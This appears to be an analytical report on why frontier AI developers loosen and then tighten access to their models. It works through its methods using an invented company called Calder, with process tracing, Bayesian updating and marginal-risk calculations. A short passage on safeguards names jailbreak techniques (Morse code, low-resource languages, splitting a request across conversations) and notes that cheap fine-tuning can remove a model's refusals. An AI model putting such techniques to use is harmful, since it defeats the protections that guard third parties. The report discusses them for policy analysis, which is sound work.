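# Why frontier AI developers loosen and then tighten access to their models

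## What access policies are and what counts as a reversal

The most capable AI models are usually called frontier models. An access policy is a developer's rule on who may use a model, in what form, for what purposes and on what terms. Some policies let anyone download and run the model. Others let customers pay to use it over the internet, and some keep it within the company that trained it.

Developers both loosen and tighten these policies. A company may publish a model and call wide access responsible because outsiders can inspect the model and build defences with it, then hold back its next model a year later and call that responsible too. Companies also disagree with one another. In April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic was giving about 40 organisations access to a model it considered too good at hacking for wide release,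 while OpenAI was responding to similar risks by trying to get its tools to more defenders.

There are four competing explanations for these reversals. The developer may have revised its estimate of the harm and benefit of release. Norms may have changed inside the company or among researchers. Competition from rivals may have made the old policy too hard to keep. Or the developer may be obeying a government or trying to head off government action. A company could give the same public reason in all four cases, so its stated reason isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Some apparent reversals need none of these explanations because the developer never changed its rule.

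### Forms of access

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, the channel that other software uses). With open weights, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download.

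Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms matter most for the study of reversals, and the developer gives up some control at each step along the scale:

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can limit or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | All use | Everything; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
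| Vetted access (hosted) | People and organisations it has approved | Requests and answers, each tied to a known user | Single approvals, volume of use, safeguards, the model itself |
| General release (hosted) | Any ordinary customer | Requests and answers, each tied to an account | Accounts, volume of use, safeguards, the model itself |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing on other people's machines | Future versions only |

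The last step, publishing the weights, is the large one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can still do after release: monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer that hosts its model can therefore undo a mistaken general release the same day, but it has none of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded, so it cannot undo a mistaken publication of weights. File-sharing platforms can take a model down, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file can post it again. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) therefore marks a break in the scale at the point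 where weights become public.

Gated download is an in-between form in which only approved people receive the file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes it from free download. The distinction is worth keeping, though the gate is weak because, as Solaiman points out, recipients can pass the weights on to others.

Safeguards are a developer's measures against misuse. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them) and monitoring of use. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues' examples include writing the request in Morse code or in a language scarce in the training data, such as Swahili, and splitting it into innocent-looking questions across several conversations. Many current models resist most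 of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

The form of access determines what a developer can do about a jailbreak. A company that hosts a model can change its safeguards for every user at once. With open weights, an attacker hardly needs a jailbreak, because further training can remove the model's refusals. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model, published by Meta, for under $200 of computing. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own data, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. But the provider of a hosted model can detect the attempt and cut the customer off.

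### The five dimensions of a policy

Besides the form of access, an access policy can change in who may use the model, what they may use it for, how strong the safeguards are, and the terms, such as how long the developer keeps customers' data.

Eligible users need their own entry because "vetted access" can describe programmes of very different sizes. Anthropic's programme gave vetted access to about 40 organisations. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own vetted programme as growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A developer could move from the first scale to the second, a considerable loosening, without changing the form of access.

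Permitted uses can vary by subject within a single model. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, proposes sorting content into three groups. Models would withhold one group from practically everyone, share another with verified scientists under institutional oversight, and share the rest freely. This remains a proposal because nobody has yet set up systematic user verification for AI biosecurity.

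An access policy covers more than whether a model has been released, because safeguards can differ between two customers of the same model. OpenAI's Daybreak range of cybersecurity products, for example, has two grades of approval, Blue and Red. Ordinary customers of GPT-6.2 Astra get the standard safeguards, while organisations with Red approval can switch on a mode in which the model refuses less. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals cannot apply for Red. Approved users may work only on systems that they own or are authorised to test, and they may not resell the access. Approval does not include zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers, which OpenAI handles separately.

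Because the dimensions are separate, a developer can loosen one while tightening another. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as open to approved partners only. Anthropic keeps requests and answers for both models for at least 30 days by default, explaining that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible customers could use earlier Claude models with zero data retention. Fable therefore combined a wide release with stricter data terms, so neither "loose" nor "tight" describes its access policy as a whole.

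The terms can then change on their own. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after pushback from business customers. The headline overstates the change, since the 30-day minimum was still the default in November. Eligible customers could avoid it only on the Fable models, and only until a new monitoring system was ready.

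Practical access differs from policy. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000 before servers. Anyone could download the weights, but few people could run them at home. Cheaper chips would let more people use such a model without any decision by Meta, so they do not belong in a record of its policy, whereas a price cut by the developer would be recorded as a change in terms.

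### Reversals and their lookalikes

A reversal occurs when a developer changes the direction of its access policy on one dimension, for example, by publishing model weights and later withholding them. This report compares each change with the last position the developer took or promised on that dimension, regardless of what its rivals do. If a developer tightens access and then tightens it again, the second restriction is part of the same reversal.

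A rule change is a reversal in which the developer changes its criterion for granting access. These reversals most need explaining, but three other things can look the same to outsiders.

A staged release that goes to plan is not a reversal. Solaiman defines staged release as release in steps over a predetermined time, as when OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Access widens, but the developer decided on this beforehand. The test is whether the schedule was public, or at least written down, before the first step. Bengio and colleagues use the term more loosely, for release to progressively larger groups, and by that definition almost any loosening could be called a stage in hindsight. If a developer stops halfway through its schedule or skips a step, that may well be a reversal.

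In another case, the rule stays the same but the result changes. Many developers have published safety policies that Zhang describes as sets of if-then commitments. If a model's measured abilities cross a threshold, specified restrictions follow. A lower threshold might lead to access for verified users only, and a higher one to no public release. A developer with such a policy can publish one model and withhold the next without changing its mind, because the model, its safeguards, or the world has changed.

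It is hard to show that a rule stayed constant. Anthropic designates a Covered Model when its capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. The company applies this standing criterion model by model, but an outsider could not use it to predict the decision on a new model. Under a criterion this vague, nearly any decision can be presented as a new result under the same rule, so such cases are best recorded as "undetermined". A developer can also change a rule without announcing it, by keeping the wording and the threshold but replacing the test used to apply them.

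The remaining kind of change that can be mistaken for a reversal is one ordered from outside. If a government or court compels a developer to cut off some users, access changes, but the developer's own criterion for granting it may not. If the company restricts more than the order demands, or keeps the restriction after the order lapses, the extra restriction is its own decision. So is any restriction it adopts because it expects an order. Leaks and thefts also change access without any decision by the developer. Solaiman notes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, while a staged release was still under way.

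### How to record a reversal

Each change on each dimension gets its own record, with these entries:

1. The rule before and the rule after, in the developer's own words where possible. If the developer never wrote a rule down, the record should give its practice and label it as such.
2. The dimension, and whether the change loosened or tightened it.
3. The date of the decision and the date of the announcement. These can lie months apart, and an event between them cannot have caused the decision, although it may have shaped the announcement.
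4. Who decided: the board, the chief executive, a safety committee, a product team. "The company" is a poor entry, but often it is the only one available.
5. The reason given, word for word, and to whom. A company may tell its investors something other than what it tells a legislature.
6. Whether the developer called the change temporary, and if so what date or condition would end it.

The first entry causes the most trouble because companies rewrite their policy pages in place. At one point, OpenAI's Daybreak page dated its latest update only as "36 minutes ago". An earlier copy of Anthropic's page linked to retention practices for "Mythos-class models", but by November the link read "Covered Models". That edit may only change the name, but nobody could check this without dated copies.

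### An invented example

Calder is an invented developer with a published rule for releasing its models. Under the rule, Calder publishes a model's weights if the model completes fewer than 20 of a fixed set of 100 hacking tasks, and otherwise offers only hosted access. Its model Calder 1 completes 6 of the tasks, so the company publishes the weights in March of year one.

Calder 2 completes 31. In May of year two the company withholds the weights and opens hosted access to 200 approved firms, announcing that all customers will get access in six weeks, which they do in June. The May decision applies Calder's old rule to a stronger model, and the June opening follows its schedule, so neither is a reversal, although the press reports a U-turn toward closing in May and another toward opening in June. Calder does tighten its terms with Calder 2, however, by starting to keep business customers'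 requests for 30 days, when before it kept none.

Calder 3 is a smaller, cheaper model that completes 12 tasks. On 3 February of year three, the board decides to stop publishing weights. The company announces this on 20 March, when it releases Calder 3 to all customers as a hosted service. We can classify the decision by applying the old rule to Calder 3 and the new rule to Calder 1. Calder would have published Calder 3's weights under the old rule and withheld Calder 1's under the new one, so the criterion has changed and this is a rule change. On the same day, Calder also drops the 30-day retention, which is a reversal in the opposite direction on another dimension.

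| Entry | Weights | Data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before | Publish if the model completes fewer than 20 of 100 tasks | Keep business customers' requests for 30 days |
| Rule after | Publish no weights | Keep no requests |
| Dimension and direction | Form of access, tighter | Terms, looser |
| Decision | 3 February, year three | Unknown |
| Announcement | 20 March, year three | 20 March, year three |
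| Who decided | The board | Unknown |
| Reason given | "Nobody can recall published weights" | "Our customers asked for this" |
| Called temporary? | "For now", with no date or condition | No |

In September a government orders Calder to cut off customers in one country, and Calder complies. This restriction is not counted because the government ordered it. The order lapses in December, but Calder keeps the block in place. From that day the restriction is Calder's own and must be recorded.

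The reason given in the weights column, that published weights cannot be recalled, was already true in year one, when Calder published them. The statement may be sincere, but it cannot explain why the board changed the rule in February of year three.

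## How to test rival explanations of a company's decision

An analyst can describe almost any company decision as a weighing of benefits against drawbacks. Suppose that Calder, the invented developer, stopped publishing weights because criminals might use them, because customers were leaving for a rival, or because it feared a fine. The analyst can count any of these as a drawback and conclude that Calder stopped when the drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits. No evidence about what happened inside the company could contradict that conclusion. If Calder had kept publishing, the same analyst would have concluded that the benefits were still larger.

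The political scientist Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, warns against theories that fit every possible event, because no evidence can count against them. He also mentions a politician who explained her defeat by saying she didn't get enough votes. "Restriction had become the cheaper option" is a similar explanation, true but missing what made restriction cheaper.

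### Four definitions that can conflict

The four explanations compete only if each is narrow enough to be wrong:

- A revised estimate of harm or benefit means that the developer has changed its view of what a release would do to users and third parties. The developer's own gains and losses do not count.
- Changed norms means that people in the company, or researchers whose opinion matters to it, have changed their view of what is proper, even if they expect the same consequences as before.
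- Competitive pressure means that the developer's position relative to its rivals has changed, or that it expects a change.
- Expected or actual regulation means that the developer has changed its expectation of what governments will do, including courts and agencies.

These definitions separate the harms to a company that the broad account groups together. Lost sales fall under competition and fines under regulation. Where damage to reputation falls depends on whether the company fears the opinion of customers who might switch to a rival, researchers who think the release improper, or legislators who might respond with a law.

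One event can also support several explanations. If a rival publishes a model as strong as Calder's, Calder may decide that publishing its own would now add little harm, since criminals already have an equivalent. It may also decide that it can no longer charge for access. The first reason is a revised estimate of harm and the second is competitive pressure, so the analyst has to find out which belief led to the board's decision.

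An explanation should also be tested against specific rivals. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives the example of a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it, and much stronger evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger. Asking whether competition caused Calder's decision "or not" is therefore too vague, because "not" could mean that the safety team was frightened or that a minister sent a letter, and these would leave different evidence.

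### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is a method for testing causal explanations within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator works out what would have happened between the supposed cause and the decision if the explanation were true, including who learned what and when, and then looks for evidence of it. The method suits access policy because there are few frontier developers and their decisions are too varied for statistical analysis to be of much use.

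Van Evera grades a test by how certain and how unique its prediction is. A prediction is certain if the explanation can hardly be true without it, and unique if no rival explanation makes the same prediction. A murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, so a suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in town doesn't prove guilt. This is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to stay in contention. In a smoking-gun test, finding the gun in a suspect's hand is close to proof of guilt, but not finding it doesn't clear the suspect, because few murderers are caught holding one. A doubly decisive test can either confirm an explanation or rule it out, as when a security camera records the faces of bank robbers. A straw-in-the-wind test provides only weak evidence, whether the explanation passes or fails.

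Applied to Calder's decision of 3 February to stop publishing weights, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Did Calder hire a lobbyist in January? | Slight support for regulation | Slight doubt about regulation |
| Hoop | Did anyone at Calder learn something new about harm or benefit before the vote? | The harm explanation survives, with little added support | The harm explanation fails |
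| Smoking gun | Do the minutes show the chief executive arguing that Calder can stop because its main rival has just stopped? | Strong support for competition | Slight doubt about competition, since minutes leave much out |
| Doubly decisive | The board had privately resolved to keep publishing unless a licensing bill cleared committee. Did the bill clear before the vote? | Strong support for regulation over its rivals | The regulation explanation fails |

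Collier cautions against treating the categories rigidly, because the strength of a test depends on what the investigator already knows. The hoop test in the table works only if we have a full record of what Calder's staff knew. If the company keeps few records, finding no sign of new information is only a straw in the wind. Doubly decisive tests are rare, and Van Evera concedes that most of the predictions we usually work with are straws in the wind. Investigators therefore need a way to combine weak evidence.

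### A worked update

Fairfield and Charman replace the four categories with a continuous scale. They assume each explanation is true in turn and ask how likely the evidence would be. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours the first over the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, then combines these ratios with the investigator's initial beliefs.

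Suppose a developer restricts a model within a week of a rival doing the same, and there is no new evaluation of the model. We have four possible main causes and no reason to prefer any of them, so each starts with a probability of 25%. We then have to assume how likely the evidence would be if each were the main cause.

A company acting on a new estimate of harm would normally have a new evaluation, so we assume 0.1. Norms can spread from one company to another, though seldom in a week, so we assume 0.3. A company that had wanted to restrict but feared losing customers could act as soon as its rival did, which makes the evidence fairly likely under competition, at 0.6. For regulation we assume 0.2, since both companies might have had the same warning from a government. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the evidence, and dividing by the total of the four products,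 gives the updated figures:

| Main cause | Start | Probability of the evidence | Product | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8% |
| Norms | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 25% |
| Competition | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | 50% |
| Regulation | 25% | 0.2 | 0.050 | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.300 | 100% |

Competition doubles to 50%, which makes it only as likely as the other three explanations combined. Norms stays at 25% because its assumed probability of 0.3 equals the average of the four.

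The evidence is weaker than it may look in the table. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that separate pieces can be added. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Here the ratio is 6 for competition over the harm estimate, or about 8 decibels, and 2 for competition over norms, or about 3 decibels, which in sound is about the smallest change that people notice.

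The result also depends heavily on figures that we made up:

| Assumption changed | Harm estimate | Norms | Competition | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| We know only that no evaluation has been *published* (harm estimate 0.3) | 21% | 21% | 43% | 14% |
| Norms spread faster (norms 0.5, competition 0.4) | 8% | 42% | 33% | 17% |
| Competition starts at 10% and the others at 30% | 13% | 38% | 25% | 25% |

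The second row describes the usual position of an outsider, who rarely knows what a company has tested in private. In the last two rows, the norms explanation overtakes the competition explanation, although only our assumptions have changed. Fairfield and Charman likewise warn that when the evidence is mixed, small changes in the probabilities can swing their method's conclusion.

Fairfield and Charman illustrate the method with a Chilean tax reform. In 2005 the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich. It had blocked the same measure several times before. Fairfield argues that the president shamed the opposition into accepting it with a public appeal about inequality during an election campaign. Fairfield and Charman put the earlier blocking at only 3 decibels of evidence against the rival explanation that the opposition's wealthy supporters now had less to lose.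 They put it at 30 decibels against the explanation that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, because the institutions had been the same all along. For the same reason, constant pressures on an AI developer are poor explanations of a reversal.

The full exercise is laborious. The appendix that works through this one case is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered it and three others. Fairfield and Charman therefore see more value in using the numbers to locate disagreements. Two people who disagree about our example might find that they differ only on how fast norms spread between companies, which they could investigate. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) thinks the logic helps even researchers who prefer not to use numbers.

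### Ranking the sources

How much a document is worth depends on how free its author was to say something convenient. A reasonable default order, strongest first, is:

1. Internal records made before the decision, such as board papers and emails. Their authors did not yet have a decision to defend. Outsiders usually see them through lawsuits or leaks, however, and whoever releases them may choose which ones.
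2. Dated evaluations. These show what the developer could have known and when, though they don't show that the board read them or cared.
3. Sworn testimony. Lying under oath is a crime, which discourages invention. It does less to discourage forgetting, and witnesses often testify years later with a lawyer's help.
4. Securities filings. A company can be liable for misleading its investors, but its lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A mention of regulation therefore tells us little, while a passage that is new this year may tell us more. Privately held developers may file very little.
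5. Staff accounts. An employee may have been in the room and may be willing to contradict the company. Some are angry, some hold shares, and many know only their own department.
6. Public announcements. The company writes these to persuade people, usually after it has decided.

This order can change when a lower-ranked source is more specific. A detailed account from someone who attended the meeting is stronger evidence than a vague line in a filing.

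Announcements come last because companies have the same reason to make them under every explanation. Calder said that it had stopped publishing weights because nobody can take them back once they are released. For Fairfield and Charman, the evidence would be that Calder said this, and they would ask how likely Calder was to say it under each explanation. A company worried about criminals would say it, and so would one that wanted to stop rivals from building on its weights or to reassure a legislature. If the statement had a probability of 0.9 under all four explanations, each explanation would stay at 25%.

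A statement against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence. Suppose Calder's chief executive tells a legislative committee that the company's tests found no new danger, and that it stopped publishing its weights because rivals were using them for free. Few executives would volunteer this even if it were true, so we might give the statement a probability of 0.05 if competition was the real cause. If the real cause was a new estimate of harm, the statement would be a damaging falsehood with no obvious purpose, and its probability is probably no more than 0.002. The statement is unlikely under either explanation, but these figures make it 25 times as likely under competition, which is about 14 decibels of evidence.

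The same words would be much weaker evidence if addressed to shareholders, because they would make the chief executive look careful with their money.

Repeated statements of the same explanation add less evidence than they seem to. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman counted statements by the former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because members of the government would have discussed the reform with each other. They gave the combined statements a weight of 10 decibels, noting that the government had a reason to tell this story even if it was false. A developer's blog post, its chief executive's interviews and its staff's posts on the same day deserve similar treatment.

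The details of a restriction are also evidence of its cause, and a company can't change them as easily as its stated reasons. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome but usually give it different features. For example, a developer worried about hacking might block hacking requests from everyone, while one worried about imitation might forbid customers to train competing models on its model's answers. Wang presents this as only a partial solution to finding causes within a case. A company with both worries may well impose both restrictions.

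### Several causes at once

The worked example assumed one main cause. Zaks (2017) writes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. Collier accepts in a later addendum to his article that process tracing needs a wider view of how rival explanations relate. Evidence for competition is not automatically evidence against norms, since both may have contributed.

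To keep rival explanations from overlapping, Fairfield and Charman include mixtures of motives in the list. With two motives, the candidates would be predominantly the first, both but mostly the first, both about equally, both but mostly the second, and predominantly the second. These are mutually exclusive in principle, but researchers still have to define "mostly". For access decisions, the main cause can be defined as the change whose absence would have made the reversal least likely to happen when it did. If either of two changes would have been enough alone, neither is the main cause, and the case should be recorded as joint.

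Adding a new explanation means redoing the calculation. Suppose that staff at our developer had demanded a restriction for months, and management had refused until the rival moved. We add this joint explanation as a fifth, start all five at 20%, and assume that the evidence would have a probability of 0.7 if it were true. The joint explanation then gets 37%, competition alone 32%, norms alone 16%, regulation 11% and the harm estimate 5%. These figures are too rough for a narrow lead either way between the joint explanation and competition alone to mean much.

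Joint explanations have the same problem as the broad cost-benefit account, because enough causes combined can fit any decision. So each cause needs its own evidence. In this example, we'd want a dated letter from the staff and some record that management had refused because it feared losing customers.

The list can also be incomplete. A developer might restrict a model because it has run short of chips to serve it, or because a new chief executive has different preferences. The percentages in the example cover only the listed explanations, so they add up to 100% even if the true cause is missing.

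### Famous cases and similar companies

The best-known reversals are a poor sample because journalists report the dramatic ones and companies publicise the ones that flatter them. Suppose developers restricted their models 20 times, and a rival followed within a week in two of those cases. If only those two become famous, it will look as if companies always follow each other. The other 18 show that the pressure to follow a rival was usually too weak, or that it works only in combination with some other condition.

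Timing can mislead in the same way. If some rival restricts something every fortnight, half of all possible dates fall within a week after one of these moves. A restriction with an unrelated cause would then have a 50% chance of seeming to follow a rival's, and the competition explanation in our example would lose most of its support. Researchers can address this by collecting cases by a fixed rule, such as every change made by a named set of developers over a set period, and by including occasions when pressure rose but no developer changed anything.

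An investigator can also compare companies with similar backgrounds but different outcomes, and look for what else differs between them. Van Evera calls this the method of difference. The more alike the companies are, the fewer candidate causes remain. Suppose Calder and another invented developer, Harrow, have equally capable models, similar test results and the same government. Calder earns its money by selling access to its models, while Harrow gives its models away and earns its money from advertising. After a cheap rival appears, Calder stops publishing weights and Harrow continues to publish them. This points toward competition as the explanation, because the harm and the law were the same for both companies.

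Real companies are never so well matched. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to similar hacking risks with vetted programmes of very different sizes, but the companies also differ in many other ways. Companies also react to each other. Harrow may have kept publishing because Calder had stopped, seeing a chance to win over Calder's users. In that case, competition explains both decisions, even though they went in opposite directions.

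Cases in which the pressures conflict are some of the most useful. Van Evera gives an explanation extra credit if it passes a test under conditions that work against it. If a developer keeps a restriction even though it is losing customers because of it and no government has shown any interest, it becomes much more plausible that a harm estimate or a norm outweighed the lost sales. If the developer loosens the restriction instead, its concern may still have been real but outweighed by the lost sales.

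## Revised estimates of harm and benefit

The simplest explanation of a reversal is that the developer revised its estimate of harm or benefit. To test this explanation on real cases, we need to know how a developer would use such an estimate to decide on access.

### The release inequality

A developer that reasons this way works with four figures. It estimates what it would gain from wider access, counting its own revenue and whatever value it places on the good that users would do. It estimates how much the release would add to the probability of a serious harm, and how large the damage would be. Then it takes some share of that damage into account, usually well below all of it, because most of the cost would fall on strangers. It releases the model when

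gain > share × added probability × damage

Suppose wider access to a model would bring Calder $100 million. The damage would be $10 billion, and Calder takes a tenth of it into account, or $1 billion. The gain then exceeds the expected cost as long as the added probability is below 10%. Calder's estimate changes twice in a year:

| Month | What Calder learns | Added probability | Expected cost to Calder | Decision |
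|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | First tests find little danger | 2% | $20m | Release |
| June | New tests find abilities that the first ones missed | 15% | $150m | Restrict |
| October | New classifiers block most harmful requests | 3% | $30m | Release |

Calder has applied the same rule three times, and the result has changed twice. The press would report both changes as reversals of policy, although the rule stayed the same.

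Other explanations, such as competitive pressure and regulation, can change Calder's decision through the same inequality. If a rival's success makes market share more valuable and Calder's gain doubles to $200 million, the cut-off rises to 20%, and Calder would release the model even at 15%. If a new liability law makes Calder count half the damage, the cut-off falls to 2%, and Calder would restrict the model even at 3%. Calder's view of the harm stays the same in both cases. Only a change in the probability, the damage or the benefit to other people supports the explanation in this section, so an analyst has to find out which figure changed.

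Calder's rule can also be bad for everyone else. In January, the full expected damage was $200 million, twice Calder's gain. A developer that counted all the damage would have set its cut-off at 1% and withheld the model from the start, unless the benefit to users made up the difference.

### Marginal risk

The probability in the inequality is an added probability, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. In their six-step method, the analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend itself against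 the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried their method of assessing marginal risk on two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a particular person. The first judgement applies to the models of early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since then. Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had left out parts of the analysis.

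A rival's release can reduce the risk that a developer adds by releasing its own model. Suppose the chance of a major attack next year is 5% if Calder withholds its weights and 20% if it publishes them. Publishing adds 15 percentage points, so Calder withholds. Then a rival publishes an equally capable model, and the chance of an attack rises to 18% even if Calder withholds its weights. Publishing them would now add only 2 points, so Calder, still judging by the added risk, publishes. Calder may therefore loosen its policy because the world has become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company considers, among other things, whether other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards before it deploys a model. If so, its own release probably adds little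 risk.

A rival's release could lead Calder to loosen access because of competition or because Calder's own release would now add less risk. The kind of model the rival released helps to show which explanation is more likely. A hosted model with strong safeguards can take Calder's customers while giving attackers very little, so if Calder publishes its weights in response, marginal risk is a poor explanation. Loosening after the release of an open-weight model that few businesses want but attackers can easily adapt would suggest marginal risk rather than competition.

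A limit on marginal risk may not limit total risk, because the baseline moves with each release. If ten developers release models in turn, and each adds 2 points to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 20 points although no single release comes near a 10% cut-off. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad risk management for developers to compare each new open-weight release with their own last one.

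It is also unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models, or models that rivals are expected to release (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). If it includes rivals' expected models, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines in practice. The choice of baseline matters for studying reversals because a developer that compares one model with web search and the next with its rivals' models has changed its criterion, even if it describes both decisions as assessments of marginal risk.

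### The value of waiting

So far, Calder has treated its estimate as final. Suppose instead that Calder thinks the added probability is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, and that a three-month test will show which. Its estimate is the average, 8%, which is below its cut-off of 10%. For simplicity, assume that the gain and the expected damage build up evenly over one year, and that hosting the model brings the same gain and risk as publishing it.

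Over the full year, the low-risk version is worth $90 million to Calder after the expected damage it counts, and the high-risk version loses $50 million. The average is $20 million. The test lets Calder keep the good case and avoid the bad one:

| Choice | First three months | Next nine months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $5m | $15m | $20m |
| Wait, and publish only if the test finds low risk | $0 | $33.75m | $33.75m |
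| Open hosted access now, and withdraw it if the test finds high risk | $5m | $33.75m | $38.75m |

Waiting before publishing weights is worth an extra $13.75 million, but waiting before opening hosted access would cost $5 million, because Calder can learn while it sells. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". A single estimate from one safety team can therefore justify launching hosted access immediately and delaying publication of the weights, which outsiders could easily mistake for indecision.

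The example makes hosted access look slightly more reversible than it is. Withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done with it, and a rival may already have used its answers to train another model, which is called distillation. But *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", meaning that developers cannot withdraw them after release.

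Calder said that nobody can recall published weights. That was already true before year three, but combined with growing uncertainty it could explain the reversal. If the board became less sure in January of year three what its models could do, being unable to recall them mattered more in February than it had before.

Waiting for a test result is useful only if the result could change the decision. If the worst possible result were 9%, Calder would publish anyway and should do so now. A developer that says it is waiting for more information should be able to name the test and the result that would stop the release.

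### Who has to wait

When a developer withholds a model, some people find an alternative faster than others. Commey (2026) builds a mathematical model of this difference in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and many have few resources. The developer can choose controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication of the weights, open weights with default safeguards, or open weights with almost no safeguards.

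Commey gives the developer and society different objectives:

developer: profit − χ × discounted harm

society: discounted (benefit − harm) − irreversible loss

Here χ (chi) is the share of harm that the developer takes into account, like Calder's one-tenth. Discounting makes later years count for less. The irreversible loss covers damage that persists because nobody can recall copied model weights.

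A developer's objective can differ from society's in ways that lead it to restrict a model too much or too little. It may keep a model closed to protect subscription revenue, even though defenders would benefit greatly from having the weights. It may also publish weights to undercut a competitor's product, even though misuse would harm other people. A policy that is bad for society therefore does not prove that the developer's estimates were insincere. The developer may have followed them faithfully but given too little weight to the harms or benefits to others.

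The best-known part of the argument will probably be what Commey calls access inversion. Let λ be the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model, and ρ the yearly discount rate. If the chance of finding a substitute is constant over time, the group's expected discounted time with one is

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With an assumed discount rate of 0.10, A is about 9.05 for adversaries and 8.75 for defenders, compared with 10 for a group that has the model from the first day. Withholding the model therefore takes about 0.95 discounted years of access from the adversaries it is meant to stop and 1.25 from defenders. With Commey's own discount rate of 0.35, A is about 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90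 for defenders. Whatever the discount rate, adversaries lose less access than defenders if they find substitutes faster.

This doesn't mean the developer should publish. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, then without immediate release, adversaries would on average still lack 39% of its usefulness after one year, and defenders 50%. Immediate release gives each group the share it would lack. Opportunistic attackers, who might never have found a substitute, gain close to 100%. Whether defenders' gains outweigh attackers' depends on how much harm each group does or prevents with the model.

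A simplified version of the model has a tipping point. Take the amount by which broad release would do worse than control if adversaries could never find a substitute, and divide it by the total harm they would do if they had the model from the start. Call the result θ (theta). Broad release becomes the better policy once adversaries' substitution rate exceeds

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

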